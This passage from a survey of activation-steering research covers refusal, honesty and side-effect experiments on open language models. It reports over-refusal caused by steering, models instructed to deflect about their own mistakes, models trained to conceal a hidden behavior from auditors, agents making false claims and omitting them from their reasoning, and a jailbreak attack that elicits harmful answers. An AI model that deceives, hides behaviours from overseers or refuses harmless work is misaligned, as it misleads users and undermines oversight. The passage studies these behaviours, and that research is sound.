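where c is the clamp value, z is the feature's natural value and w is the feature's direction. With a clamp at 12, a feature that is off (z = 0) gets a push of 12. A feature that is weakly on, at 2, gets a push of 10, and one that is already at 12 gets none. If the natural value is 15, the clamp lowers it by 3 and so makes the refusal signal weaker than it was.

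On exam questions, however, the feature's natural values seem to have been too small to reduce the push much. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers multiplied the natural value instead of replacing it. Multiplying by 100 lowered MMLU by only one point, whereas the clamp at 10 lowered it by ten. If the natural value had typically been 0.1 or more, multiplying by 100 would have raised it to at least 10 and presumably caused a similar loss. The clamp at 12 therefore acted on these questions much like a fixed push of almost 12.

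Multiplying a feature's activation changes it most where it is already strongest and leaves it unchanged where it is zero, so this method protects unrelated text only if the feature is inactive there. At a factor of 250, refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 90.5% to 88.5%, while refusals of safe ones rose from 21.6% to 55.6% and MMLU accuracy fell to 43.7%. The MMLU loss implies that the refusal feature is slightly active even in ordinary exam questions, so its activation is weak evidence that the model is about to refuse.

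### Smaller clamps

Some of the damage to Phi-3 Mini reflects how high the researchers set the clamp. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with a new SAE and a range of clamp values. The better of the two features they tried gave these results:

| Clamp (Llama 3.1 8B) | Unsafe refused, Wild Guard | Unsafe refused, XSTest | Safe refused, Wild Guard | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
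| None | 59.8% | 96.0% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 96.5% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 95.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 97.0% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 94.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

A clamp at 1.5 looks like a reasonable tradeoff on Wild Guard. It adds 13 points of wanted refusals for 4 points of unwanted ones and a small loss on MMLU. Going from 2.5 to 3 adds just 2 points of wanted refusals and almost eliminates the model's ability to do arithmetic. The GSM8K score may fall so abruptly because the model works out each answer over many tokens, any of which can be wrong, while an MMLU answer is a single letter.

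On XSTest, refusals of unsafe prompts stay between 94% and 97% at every clamp in the table. No setting gains anything there, so on those prompts even the mildest clamp is an overshoot. (The paper's summary of the Llama results puts refusals of safe XSTest prompts at 60.65% for the clamp at 2.5, which is identical to the GSM8K score beside it. The full results give 8.00%, the same as without steering, so the higher figure is probably a copying error.)

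Small clamps helped Phi-3 Mini most when something had stopped it from refusing. One automated attack got harmful answers from the unsteered model 54% of the time. Clamping two refusal features to 4 cut that to 13%, while lowering the model's MMLU score by 3 points and raising its GSM8K score by 2. The researchers did not report how many safe prompts the model refused at that setting.

### How refusal works inside the model

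*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models represent harm and refusal with separate sets of features, and that the harm features help to switch on the refusal features. Feature 22373 turned up in the text of a refusal, so it may well be a refusal feature. Clamping it would then signal the model to refuse whether or not it had recognized any harm in the request, which could explain over-refusal.

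Steering with several refusal directions instead of one did not avoid over-refusal in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026). Wang, Miehling and colleagues built sets of one, two, three and five directions from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B on harmful and harmless prompts. They used each set to induce refusal and counted only coherent responses as successes. A single direction induced refusal nearly as well as five. The test questions were all harmless, so every success was also a case of over-refusal. The single direction's effect evidently does not depend on the request being harmful.

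Amplifying a superfluous feature can do a lot of damage for little benefit. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a second refusal feature to 12 together with feature 22373 in Phi-3 Mini, the refusal rate rose from 96% to 99% on unsafe Wild Guard prompts and from 68% to 90% on safe ones. MMLU accuracy fell to 26%, about the level of guessing.

Wang and colleagues also found that different extraction methods gave different directions that induced refusal about equally well, so a developer can choose among them based on their side effects. Used alone, the second Phi-3 Mini feature at 12 produced the same 94% refusal rate on unsafe XSTest prompts as feature 22373, but MMLU accuracy was 58% rather than 36%, and GSM8K accuracy was 77% rather than 36%. It was weaker on Wild Guard, where it reached 79%.

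These findings concern refusals that come from safety training. A model can also refuse because its instructions tell it to turn down every request, and Wang and colleagues could not reliably control this kind of refusal even with five directions. So a vector built from harmful prompts may cover only some of the situations in which a developer wants a model to refuse.

Different directions can have the same effect because they act through largely the same parts of the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built three refusal vectors for the same layer, one by subtracting averages and two by training. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. They then traced which connections between a model's components carried the steering effect. In the three models they studied, about 10% of the connections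 reproduced 85% of the subtraction vector's effect. In the two models where they compared all three vectors, the sets of important connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more.

They also located the effect within attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention scores determine which tokens a model draws on, and attention values determine what information it takes from them. With steering, the models refused 97% to 100% of harmless requests. They still refused 86% to 97% when the researchers held the scores at their unsteered levels, but refusals dropped to between 1% and 51% when the researchers did the same with the values. Refusal steering seems to leave the model attending to much the same tokens while changing what it takes from them. That would fit a model that writes fluent but wrong answers, but the connection is a guess because Cheng and colleagues traced the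 causes of refusals, not mistakes.

### Later attempts to strengthen refusal

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the search for a refusal feature on two Qwen3 chat models, starting from a refusal to help with hacking. They added the feature's direction to the activations instead of clamping the feature. In the larger, 4-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate on XSTest rose from 69% to 95% for unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% for safe ones. On all three test sets, this model gained more refusals of safe prompts than of unsafe ones. The researchers wanted the model to refuse everything, so they had reason to see the added refusals of safe prompts as a success.

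Their results also show that a lower starting score did not always lead to a larger gain. The larger model started lowest on Wild Guard, at 41%, but gained 14 points there, compared with 27 on XSTest. Refusals peaked at a moderate amplification strength, then fell almost to zero as the strength increased. Because He and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a model that had stopped writing sensible text would count as one that had stopped refusing.

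Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, use a more elaborate method that limits how strongly and for how long it pushes the model toward refusal. They first let the model begin an unsteered answer, identify the features that support a harmful continuation, and set those to zero. They then add refusal features, but only for the first eight tokens of the reply, by which point a refusal is usually evident. How much they add of each feature depends on how much more active it is in refusals than in other answers. They tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks, having revised the requests until the model answered nearly all of them. Explicit refusals rose from 3.7% to 63.7%, and harmful answers fell from 90.3% to 26.3%. Adding the refusal features alone raised refusals but left many harmful answers in place.

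This is a test with almost the whole scale left to gain, so it says little about a model that already refuses. Even so, the side effects were large when Ding and colleagues applied the method to every prompt. Refusals of harmless requests with similar wording rose from 3.7% to 22.3%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell only from 50.0% to 45.4%, but across that exam and a second one the model changed its answer to 26.4% of the questions. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, dropped from 7.25 to 3.15 out of 10. Multiple-choice accuracy alone would have hidden most of this damage, which nearly vanished when a gate restricted the method to prompts that looked harmful. (The paper's comparison includes a method credited to O'Brien and colleagues, but that version lowers selected features where the original raises one, so its weak results do not count against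 the original.)

O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a larger SAE, with finer features, might allow more precise steering. The newer studies do not settle whether a larger SAE would separate refusal from the abilities that suffered in Phi-3 Mini. For their 4-billion-parameter models, He and colleagues used about 16,000 features per layer and Ding and colleagues used 20,480, both fewer than the 24,576 in the original experiment. He and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 65,000 features for other Qwen3 models, but they did not compare SAE sizes in their refusal tests or measure how steering affected accuracy.

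## What happens when honesty is amplified

Experiments that amplify honesty show some of the same side effects as experiments with refusal, including wrong answers and answers with no content. Few people would ask for a less honest model, so the harm from too much honesty is harder to picture than the harm from too much refusal, which leaves harmless requests unanswered. The experiments also show how a method designed to leave honest text alone can end up steering text that was never dishonest.

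An honest model avoids contradicting its own beliefs, as far as researchers can establish them, but it can still be wrong. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements, so it also depends on how much the model knows. Many experiments set out to increase honesty but measure truthfulness.

### More true answers, fewer useful ones

Zou and colleagues tested their honesty directions on TruthfulQA. Adding a fixed direction raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama 2 13B Chat from 35.9% to 42.4%. Accuracy reached 54.0% when they computed a new direction for each question by comparing the model's activations under a truthful and an untruthful instruction, but this took more than three times as much computation.

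Their results also include an early sign that a projection can mislead. In the story about the lost gradebook, their lie detector, which sums projections over several layers, reacted to the words "say that I did better". These words come from the answer in which the model honestly reports its D−, and they describe a lie that the model goes on to reject. Since text about lying can score as dishonest, a method that steers wherever the projection is low might also steer an honest answer.

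Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered models toward true answers and tracked what the models lost in the process. Their method works on attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer. They trained a small classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and kept the heads with the most accurate classifiers. They then moved each of those outputs, x, in the direction that leads from the average false answer to the average true one:

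x → x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction for that head, and σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ. For LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta, they chose 48 heads and α = 15, which shifts each chosen head's output by fifteen standard deviations along θ at every token.

As the strength grew, the model gave more true answers, but it also replied "I have no comment" more often. TruthfulQA counts that reply as true, so a model could earn a perfect score for truthfulness by never writing anything else. The benchmark therefore multiplies the truthfulness score by a score for how informative the answers are. Li and colleagues found that this product rose and then fell as the strength increased.

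Dividing the product by the truthfulness score gives the informativeness that it implies:

| Model | True answers, before → after | True × informative, before → after | Implied informativeness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 97% → 89% |
| LLaMA-7B with example answers in the prompt | 49.5% → 53.5% | 49.5% → 51.4% | 100% → 96% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 99% → 98% |
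| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 93% → 84% |

Steering raised LLaMA-7B's truthfulness by 17.5 points with an ordinary prompt, but by only 4 points when the prompt already contained example questions with true answers. The examples had probably already brought out much of the truthfulness that steering could add. About half of the answers were still false, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the smaller gain. Steering can therefore be largely redundant well before a model is close to perfect.

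Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions. Steering increased their truthfulness by about the same amount, but Vicuna, which started out more truthful, lost more informativeness. Its perplexity on web text also rose by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.4 for Alpaca. Two models with different training are too few to show that the higher starting point caused the larger loss.

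When Li and colleagues picked individual numbers within the heads' outputs instead of whole heads, truthfulness in LLaMA-7B reached 55.3%, about ten points higher than with whole heads in the same comparison. But the method was worse overall, since the combined score was 39.2% against 42.3% and perplexity rose more than sixfold.

Steering LLaMA-7B toward truthful answers raised its accuracy on MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%, even though it made the model worse at predicting web text. A weak model that often fails to give answers it could have given can benefit from a push toward truth, even on questions nobody used to build the steering directions. Later experiments on a much stronger model had the opposite result.

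### Three ways to apply the push

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid steering tokens that are already honest. They worked with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. In each scenario, the model plays an agent that has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the person affected asks about it. Within a scenario, the system prompts differ only in the final instruction, which is either to report truthfully or to deflect.

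They collected honest and dishonest answers to 50 such scenarios and averaged the activations over each answer. They then trained a logistic regression, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to the boundary became the steering vector v, which they scaled so that a strength of 1 covers the gap between the typical dishonest answer and the typical honest one. (For honesty in Llama, this direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the usual difference of averages.)

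On the scale introduced earlier, the typical dishonest answer has a projection p of 0, the typical honest answer has a projection of 1, and the boundary lies at some value m between them. Herbster and colleagues' three methods take the following forms.

*Uniform steering* is the ordinary method, which adds αv to every token.

*Steer-to-Target-Projection* (StTP) moves every token below the boundary to one fixed target and leaves the rest alone:

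h → h + (t − p)v if p < m, where t = 1 + ασ

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the honest answers on the same scale, so the target lies α standard deviations beyond the typical honest answer. The method is related to activation capping, which keeps a projection from passing a set limit.

*Steer-to-Mirror-Projection* (StMP) also leaves tokens above the boundary alone. It moves those below in proportion to their distance from it:

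h → h + 2α(m − p)v if p < m

At α = 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it started below it. Larger values of α move it further up.

Suppose the boundary is at 0.5 and σ is 0.1, and take one token at 0.4 and another at 0.6. The table shows where each method puts them, first at a mild setting and then at the setting that Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty in Llama:

| Method and setting | Token at 0.4 moves to | Token at 0.6 moves to |
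|---|---|---|
| Uniform, α = 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| StTP, α = 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| StMP, α = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uniform, α = 4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| StTP, α = 36 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| StMP, α = 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Uniform steering moves the tokens at 0.4 and 0.6 equally far, although the classifier already counts the token at 0.6 as honest. Both selective methods leave that token in place. For the token at 0.4, StTP with α = 36 sets a target of 1 + 36 × 0.1 = 4.6, far beyond any ordinary honest answer, while StMP moves the token by 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8.

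StTP's push therefore changes abruptly at the boundary. It moves a token at 0.49 to 4.6 but leaves one at 0.51 where it is. StMP moves the token at 0.49 only to 0.57, because its push shrinks to zero as tokens get closer to the boundary. But StMP still moves a typical dishonest token from 0 to 4, the same distance as uniform steering does.

### Results on a model told to lie

Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on 112 new scenarios in which the system prompt told the model to deflect. Another language model scored each answer's honesty and coherence separately, from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured general ability on ordinary questions with MMLU and AlpacaEval, in which a judge chooses between a steered and an unsteered answer to the same request. A win rate below 50% for the steered answers means that steering made them worse.

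| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | MASK | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 94 | 53.6% | 82.2% | 50% by definition |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | 77.1% | about 69% | about 9% |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | 81.2% | 65.8% | about 9% |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 75.5% | 78.9% | about 42% |

The MASK column reports results on a test from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy. The test uses a neutral question to establish a model's belief, then pressures the model to state something else. A model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its earlier answer, but not if it repeats a mistaken belief. The honesty vector improved MASK scores even though no training scenarios came from MASK, so it captures something broader than admitting mistakes at work.

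All three methods undid much of the effect of the instruction to lie, but none reached the honesty score of 93 that the unsteered Llama got under an honest instruction. A model that already behaves this well could gain at most 7 points on this scale from steering, while uniform steering at the chosen strength would lower its MMLU score by about 13 points. Herbster and colleagues did not steer the model under the honest instruction, so the actual gain could be smaller.

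The coherence scores don't reflect most of the damage. They are close together partly because the researchers considered only settings that kept coherence above 90% of the honest baseline. The judge also rated language and relevance, not correctness. Llama under StTP still wrote fluently enough to score 87 for coherence but lost 16 points on MMLU. Similarly, the steered Phi-3 Mini gave wrong exam answers without refusing any questions.

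The methods ranked in the same order on MT-Bench as on the other two ability tests. StMP stayed close to the unsteered score, while StTP and uniform steering both fell below it, and uniform steering dropped sharply at higher strengths. Herbster and colleagues describe StMP as preserving ability on all three benchmarks. This is fair for MMLU and MT-Bench, but on the third its win rate was 42%, so judges still preferred the unsteered answers somewhat more often.

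StMP also scored lower on honesty, with 62 points against 75 and 77. Part of its advantage may come from weaker steering overall, and a fairer comparison would match the methods on honesty before comparing their side effects. The honesty gap was wider on Qwen, where uniform steering scored 80, StTP 66 and StMP 54, up from 31 without steering. StTP lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, and StMP by no more than about 2.5. The researchers describe MMLU losses from uniform steering on Qwen only for compassion steering or at higher strengths. The case for selective honesty steering is therefore weaker on Qwen than on Llama. On MASK, the three methods performed almost equally, raising Qwen's score from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

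A further test, on toxicity, compares the methods at similar levels of the trait. With a system prompt that told Llama to insult people, uniform steering raised its non-toxicity score from 20 to 85, while the selective methods, StTP and StMP, raised it to 83 and 79. On AlpacaEval, where few requests would prompt abusive answers, both selective methods kept win rates between 44% and 53% at every strength. With uniform steering, the win rate fell to 37% at a strength of 1 and to 6% at 3, the strength it had needed to reach 85. The two tests steered different layers, 26 and 29, so the match is not exact. This is probably the clearest evidence in the paper that pushing a model toward something it already does can ruin its answers, and that checking the activation first can prevent this.

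### Repetition over a conversation

Herbster and colleagues also tested steered models in conversations. In the honesty test, a simulated user spent five turns asking about different parts of a failure that the model was supposed to conceal. All three steering methods kept Llama honest throughout and its language coherent, but they differed in how much it repeated itself, which is a common sign of overshoot. Llama reused its own sentences and phrases most under uniform steering and less under StTP. Under StMP, it repeated itself about as much as the unsteered honest model did.

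The contrast was sharper with compassion, in ten-turn conversations with a user in distress. Under uniform steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18%, and coherence declined over the conversation. Testing with single questions would not have shown this, because each reply becomes part of the text the model continues from.

### When ordinary text falls on the wrong side

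StTP should have protected Llama's exam answers, since a question about history or chemistry needs no correction. It failed because the activations for ordinary text lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the method steered them as if they were dishonest. In the worked example, an exam token at 0.4 moves by 4.2 under StTP and by 4 under uniform steering, which would explain why the two methods lost similar amounts on MMLU and AlpacaEval. StMP moves the same token by only 0.8, so a badly placed boundary does much less damage under that method.

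The classifier learned from confessions and cover-ups, and its boundary separates those two groups well. Most text belongs to neither group, and nothing in the training data determined where such text should fall. A low projection can therefore mean either that an answer is dishonest or that it has nothing to do with owning up to a mistake. The refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini had the opposite problem, since it was slightly active on exam questions that the model would not have refused.

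The failure did not occur with compassion, where StTP lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 4 points, or with honesty on Qwen. Herbster and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from where the boundary falls for one trait in one model. That is a fair reading, but it also means a developer can't know whether a selective method will leave ordinary text unaffected without measuring where such text projects.

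Some of the unnecessary intervention comes from steering the prompt as well as the answer. When the researchers steered only the generated tokens, honesty under the deflecting prompt reached 38 to 42 on Llama, compared with 62 to 77 when they steered everything. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to lie before the model begins to answer. If so, much of the benefit depends on the prompt containing such an instruction. Steering an ordinary prompt still changes how the model processes it, even though it has no instruction to lie.

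### Spreading the push across layers

The same total push can help or harm honesty depending on the layers that receive it. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread it over many layers along a bell curve. The strength at layer ℓ is

α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − c)² / 2w²)

where c is the middle layer and w sets the width of the curve. They compared this with steering a single layer on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and scored the results on MASK:

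| Model | Unsteered | Single layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |

Single-layer steering made two of the three Qwen models less honest and had no effect on the third. This more likely reflects something about Qwen models, or how well the chosen layer suited them, than a tendency for steering to stop working as honesty rises. These three models did have the highest scores to begin with, but 28 out of 100 leaves plenty of room for improvement, and the bell curve improved all three.

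In another comparison, Góral and colleagues held the total strength fixed on Llama 3.1 8B. Concentrating it in a band around the best single layer lowered the score from 20.8 to 11.9. Spreading it evenly gave 24.3, and the bell curve gave 38.0. A push toward honesty can therefore reduce honesty, even in a model with much room to improve. Góral and colleagues report no tests of general ability, so their results do not show how any of these gains affected it.

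### A ceiling for corrigibility

Neither MASK study tests steering on a model that is already near the top of the honesty scale. The closest evidence comes from Anderson and colleagues, who found that steering increased corrigibility only slightly and attribute this to their models' high starting level. They tried steering strengths from −2 to 2. The two larger models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, had the highest starting levels.

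This is more surprising than it first appears because their usual score, the difference between the logits of the two possible answers, has no upper limit. The flattening that Wolf and colleagues derive appears only in probabilities, so a ceiling in the logits needs some other cause. Perhaps the layers after the steered one respond less and less to a signal that is already strong, or the questions offered little that would make a corrigible answer more likely. Anderson and colleagues did not test their explanation.

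### How much is known about too much honesty

The "no comment" replies that Li and colleagues reported are the best evidence that pushing a model toward truth can produce an unwanted excess. They resemble over-refusal because the model avoids a false answer by giving no answer. There is little evidence for other kinds of excess, such as false confessions, needless disclosure and constant hedging.

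Herbster and colleagues' main test could hardly detect needless disclosure. Every scenario contains a real failure to admit and no secret that the model ought to keep. The judge gives its highest scores only for full disclosure, so revealing more can only improve an answer's score.

Their experiment with Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors must deceive the rest of the crew, comes closer. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. An impostor that cannot bluff is more honest than its task requires. The researchers left out uniform steering and used only the selective methods, which they said cause no measurable loss of ability, so that they could attribute the result to honesty rather than worse play. That argument does not hold for StTP, which lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the StMP result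 is more convincing.

False confessions matter most when auditors use honesty steering to find out what a model is hiding. Herbster and colleagues tried this on versions of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to conceal an unusual behavior. An automated investigator uncovered the behavior 83% to 91% of the time with the selective methods and 42% to 44% without steering. Because every model tested had a hidden behavior, the test does not show whether steering would also cause false confessions in models without one.

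The same model confesses falsely even without steering. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving questioned an unmodified Llama-3.3-70B about behaviors nobody had trained into it. It falsely confessed to inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions and to promoting itself on 7 of 40. Two Qwen models made at most one false confession in 40 on the same traits. Honesty steering might reduce these errors, because a false confession is untrue, or increase them, because the steering vector comes partly from examples of admitting mistakes. An auditor would need to know which before trusting a steered confession, and an experiment on unmodified models could settle it.

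The nearest evidence on disclosure comes from an instruction rather than from steering. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents in a workplace chat wanted a task for a confidential reason. To claim it, they had to say something false or misleading, reveal the reason, or decline to explain. An added instruction to be honest barely changed the number of false claims, which went from 30 to 28, and agents still almost never revealed a personal preference. But in their written reasoning, agents acknowledged only 12 of the 28 false claims as false before sending them, compared with 21 of 30 without the instruction. This made the lies harder to spot in the reasoning, though steering activations may work quite differently.

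Researchers can check whether honesty steering goes too far by testing it on questions unrelated to honesty. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) includes questions about arbitrary preferences, such as choosing blue or red as a favorite color, and counts any change in the answers as an error. This would catch steering that is too broad, but not a model that volunteers a user's private details or hedges a plain fact. Those problems would need their own tests.

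## How one push changes other behaviors

When developers amplify honesty, a tester might think to check for side effects such as needless hedging and leaked private details. Other side effects are harder to guess, because a push toward one behavior can change behaviors with no obvious connection to it. Researchers call this *entanglement*. If a model already shows the intended behavior, these other changes may be the push's largest effect.

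### Early surprises in Claude

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed up the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with measurements. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, using strengths from −20 to 20, and tested its general knowledge, bias and political opinions. They called the range from −5 to 5 the "sweet spot" because steering within it did little harm to MMLU accuracy for any of the features, while accuracy fell sharply outside it.

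Other behaviors changed well inside the sweet spot. When the researchers raised a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%.

The features' names were part of the problem, because Anthropic had labeled each feature by the text that activates it, which may not match what the feature makes the model write. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to be active in text about immigration. But some of the broad effects were welcome. A feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested.

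### How behaviors become entangled

Two steering vectors can overlap because the examples used to build them overlap. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to separate warmth from sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some examples written to show only one trait showed both. The researchers made the two vectors orthogonal (at right angles), but almost none of their examples were warm without also being sycophantic. A vector built from such examples probably contains little information about how to be warm without flattering anyone.

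Overlap may also come from *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts in an activation than the activation has dimensions. The directions for those concepts cannot all be at right angles, so some must overlap. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *SteeringSafety* as a hypothesis that fits their results, but they did not test it.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making the vectors for five personality traits orthogonal, so that they no longer overlapped, made steering much less effective. The overlap apparently contributed to the steering effect.

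Even orthogonal vectors can interfere, because later layers mix them. Suppose the vectors for thoroughness and caution have a cosine similarity of zero at the steered layer. After the later layers, a push of 1 toward thoroughness increases thoroughness by 1 unit and caution by 0.5 units, while a push of 1 toward caution increases caution by 1 unit and reduces thoroughness by 0.5 units.

The overlap also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the vectors for the same two traits can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Steering at a different layer therefore changes which side effects occur but does not get rid of them.

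Side effects can be much smaller than the intended change. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model toward nervousness also made it more careless, but the increase in carelessness was only 18% as large as the increase in nervousness. This is only one pair of traits, so it is weak evidence of how large side effects typically are.

### Side effects among 67 behaviors

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviors, including coding habits, empathy and refusal. The researchers used three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and built a vector for each behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behavior they were built for. The researchers steered the model with those vectors and scored its answers on all 67 behaviors.

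To measure side effects in text that was still intact, the researchers found the widest range of strengths for each vector, negative and positive, at which perplexity rose by no more than 20% and the text did not become too repetitive. At each of five strengths in that range, they generated four answers to each of 96 prompts. A judge model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on every behavior. This produced about 128,000 answers per model.

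For each pair of behaviors, they fitted a straight line to the scores on each prompt and averaged the slopes. They multiplied the average by the width of the range of steering strengths to get the change in the second behavior as steering of the first goes from its lowest strength to its highest. Amplification alone, from zero to the highest strength, covers half the range and should produce about half the change.

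| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behavior | about 22 | about 32 | about 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variation explained by cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variation explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |

Some side effects were much larger than the median. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the initiative score by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied widely. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors in that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

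Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the side effects depend on a vector's direction, not just on how much it disturbs the activations. However, the check covered only a small sample.

About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, from terse to elaborate. Vectors at the elaborate end made the models more likely to take initiative, give examples and explain things step by step, and less likely to give minimal answers or write punchy copy. Vectors at the terse end did the opposite. Length alone explained at most 19% of the variation. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation, so steering seems to make behaviors change together that vary more independently in ordinary text.

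Many side effects do not fit this pattern. When Ong and colleagues removed it from the data, roughly half of the significant effects kept most of their size. Refusal was closely tied to the pattern in Qwen but much less so in the Gemma models, so a developer who saw refusal change along with more elaborate answers in Qwen could not assume the same of Gemma.

Steering one behavior often affected a second behavior differently than steering the second affected the first. Among pairs where both effects were significant, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity cannot predict this difference, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. A high similarity is still a reason to test for a side effect,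 but a similarity near zero does not rule one out.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) that steering a model toward traits unrelated to refusal can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. They attribute the effect to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions that represent refusal. However, Ong and colleagues found that vectors more similar to their refusal vector did not increase refusal more. Both results could be right, because refusal may involve several directions, and comparing a vector with only one of them could miss its overlap with the others.

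The scores in the 67-behavior experiment come mainly from one judge model. A second model agreed closely with it on the answers both scored. One of the researchers also ranked answers for 15 behaviors, and the judge's rankings met the researchers' standard of agreement on only four. The straight lines also combine suppression with amplification, so they do not show what happens to the side effects after the steered behavior has stopped increasing.

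### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects without steering the model, which could help developers decide what to test before deployment. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and recorded the activations at the layer they would steer and at one that comes four or five layers later.

From these records they learned two things. The first was a *probe* for each behavior, a list of weights r that estimates the judge's score from the activation at the later layer. The second was a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. If v is the steering vector for behavior A and r is the probe for behavior B, the forecast for the effect of A on B is

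forecast = (Wv) · r

The matrix W estimates the push's effect at the later layer, and the probe estimates how much of behavior B that effect contains. In the example of thoroughness and caution, W turns the thoroughness vector into 1 unit of thoroughness and 0.5 of caution. The caution probe therefore gives 0.5, which forecasts that steering toward thoroughness increases caution. When W is applied to the caution vector instead, the thoroughness probe gives −0.5, which forecasts that steering toward caution reduces thoroughness. The two forecasts can differ because the calculation uses a vector for the steered behavior and a probe for the measured one.

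The researchers tested the method on behaviors whose measured side effects they had held back. For the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But plain cosine similarity did nearly as well, at 66% to 75%, and the difference between it and the method was not statistically significant for any of the three models.

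The forecast ranked all the side effects of a new steering vector better than cosine similarity did. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast also works for behaviors that no vector steers reliably, because it needs only a probe for the behavior it predicts.

It still predicts the size of side effects poorly. Its top tenth of predictions included only 18% to 23% of the side effects that were actually in the top tenth, although it got the sign of those right at least 90% of the time. Some behaviors change under almost any push, and a simple average of how much each behavior had changed in earlier experiments identified the largest effects better.

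### Side effects when there is little to gain

Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 18 datasets that cover nine aspects of safety. Their measure of success takes the starting level into account:

effectiveness = (steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

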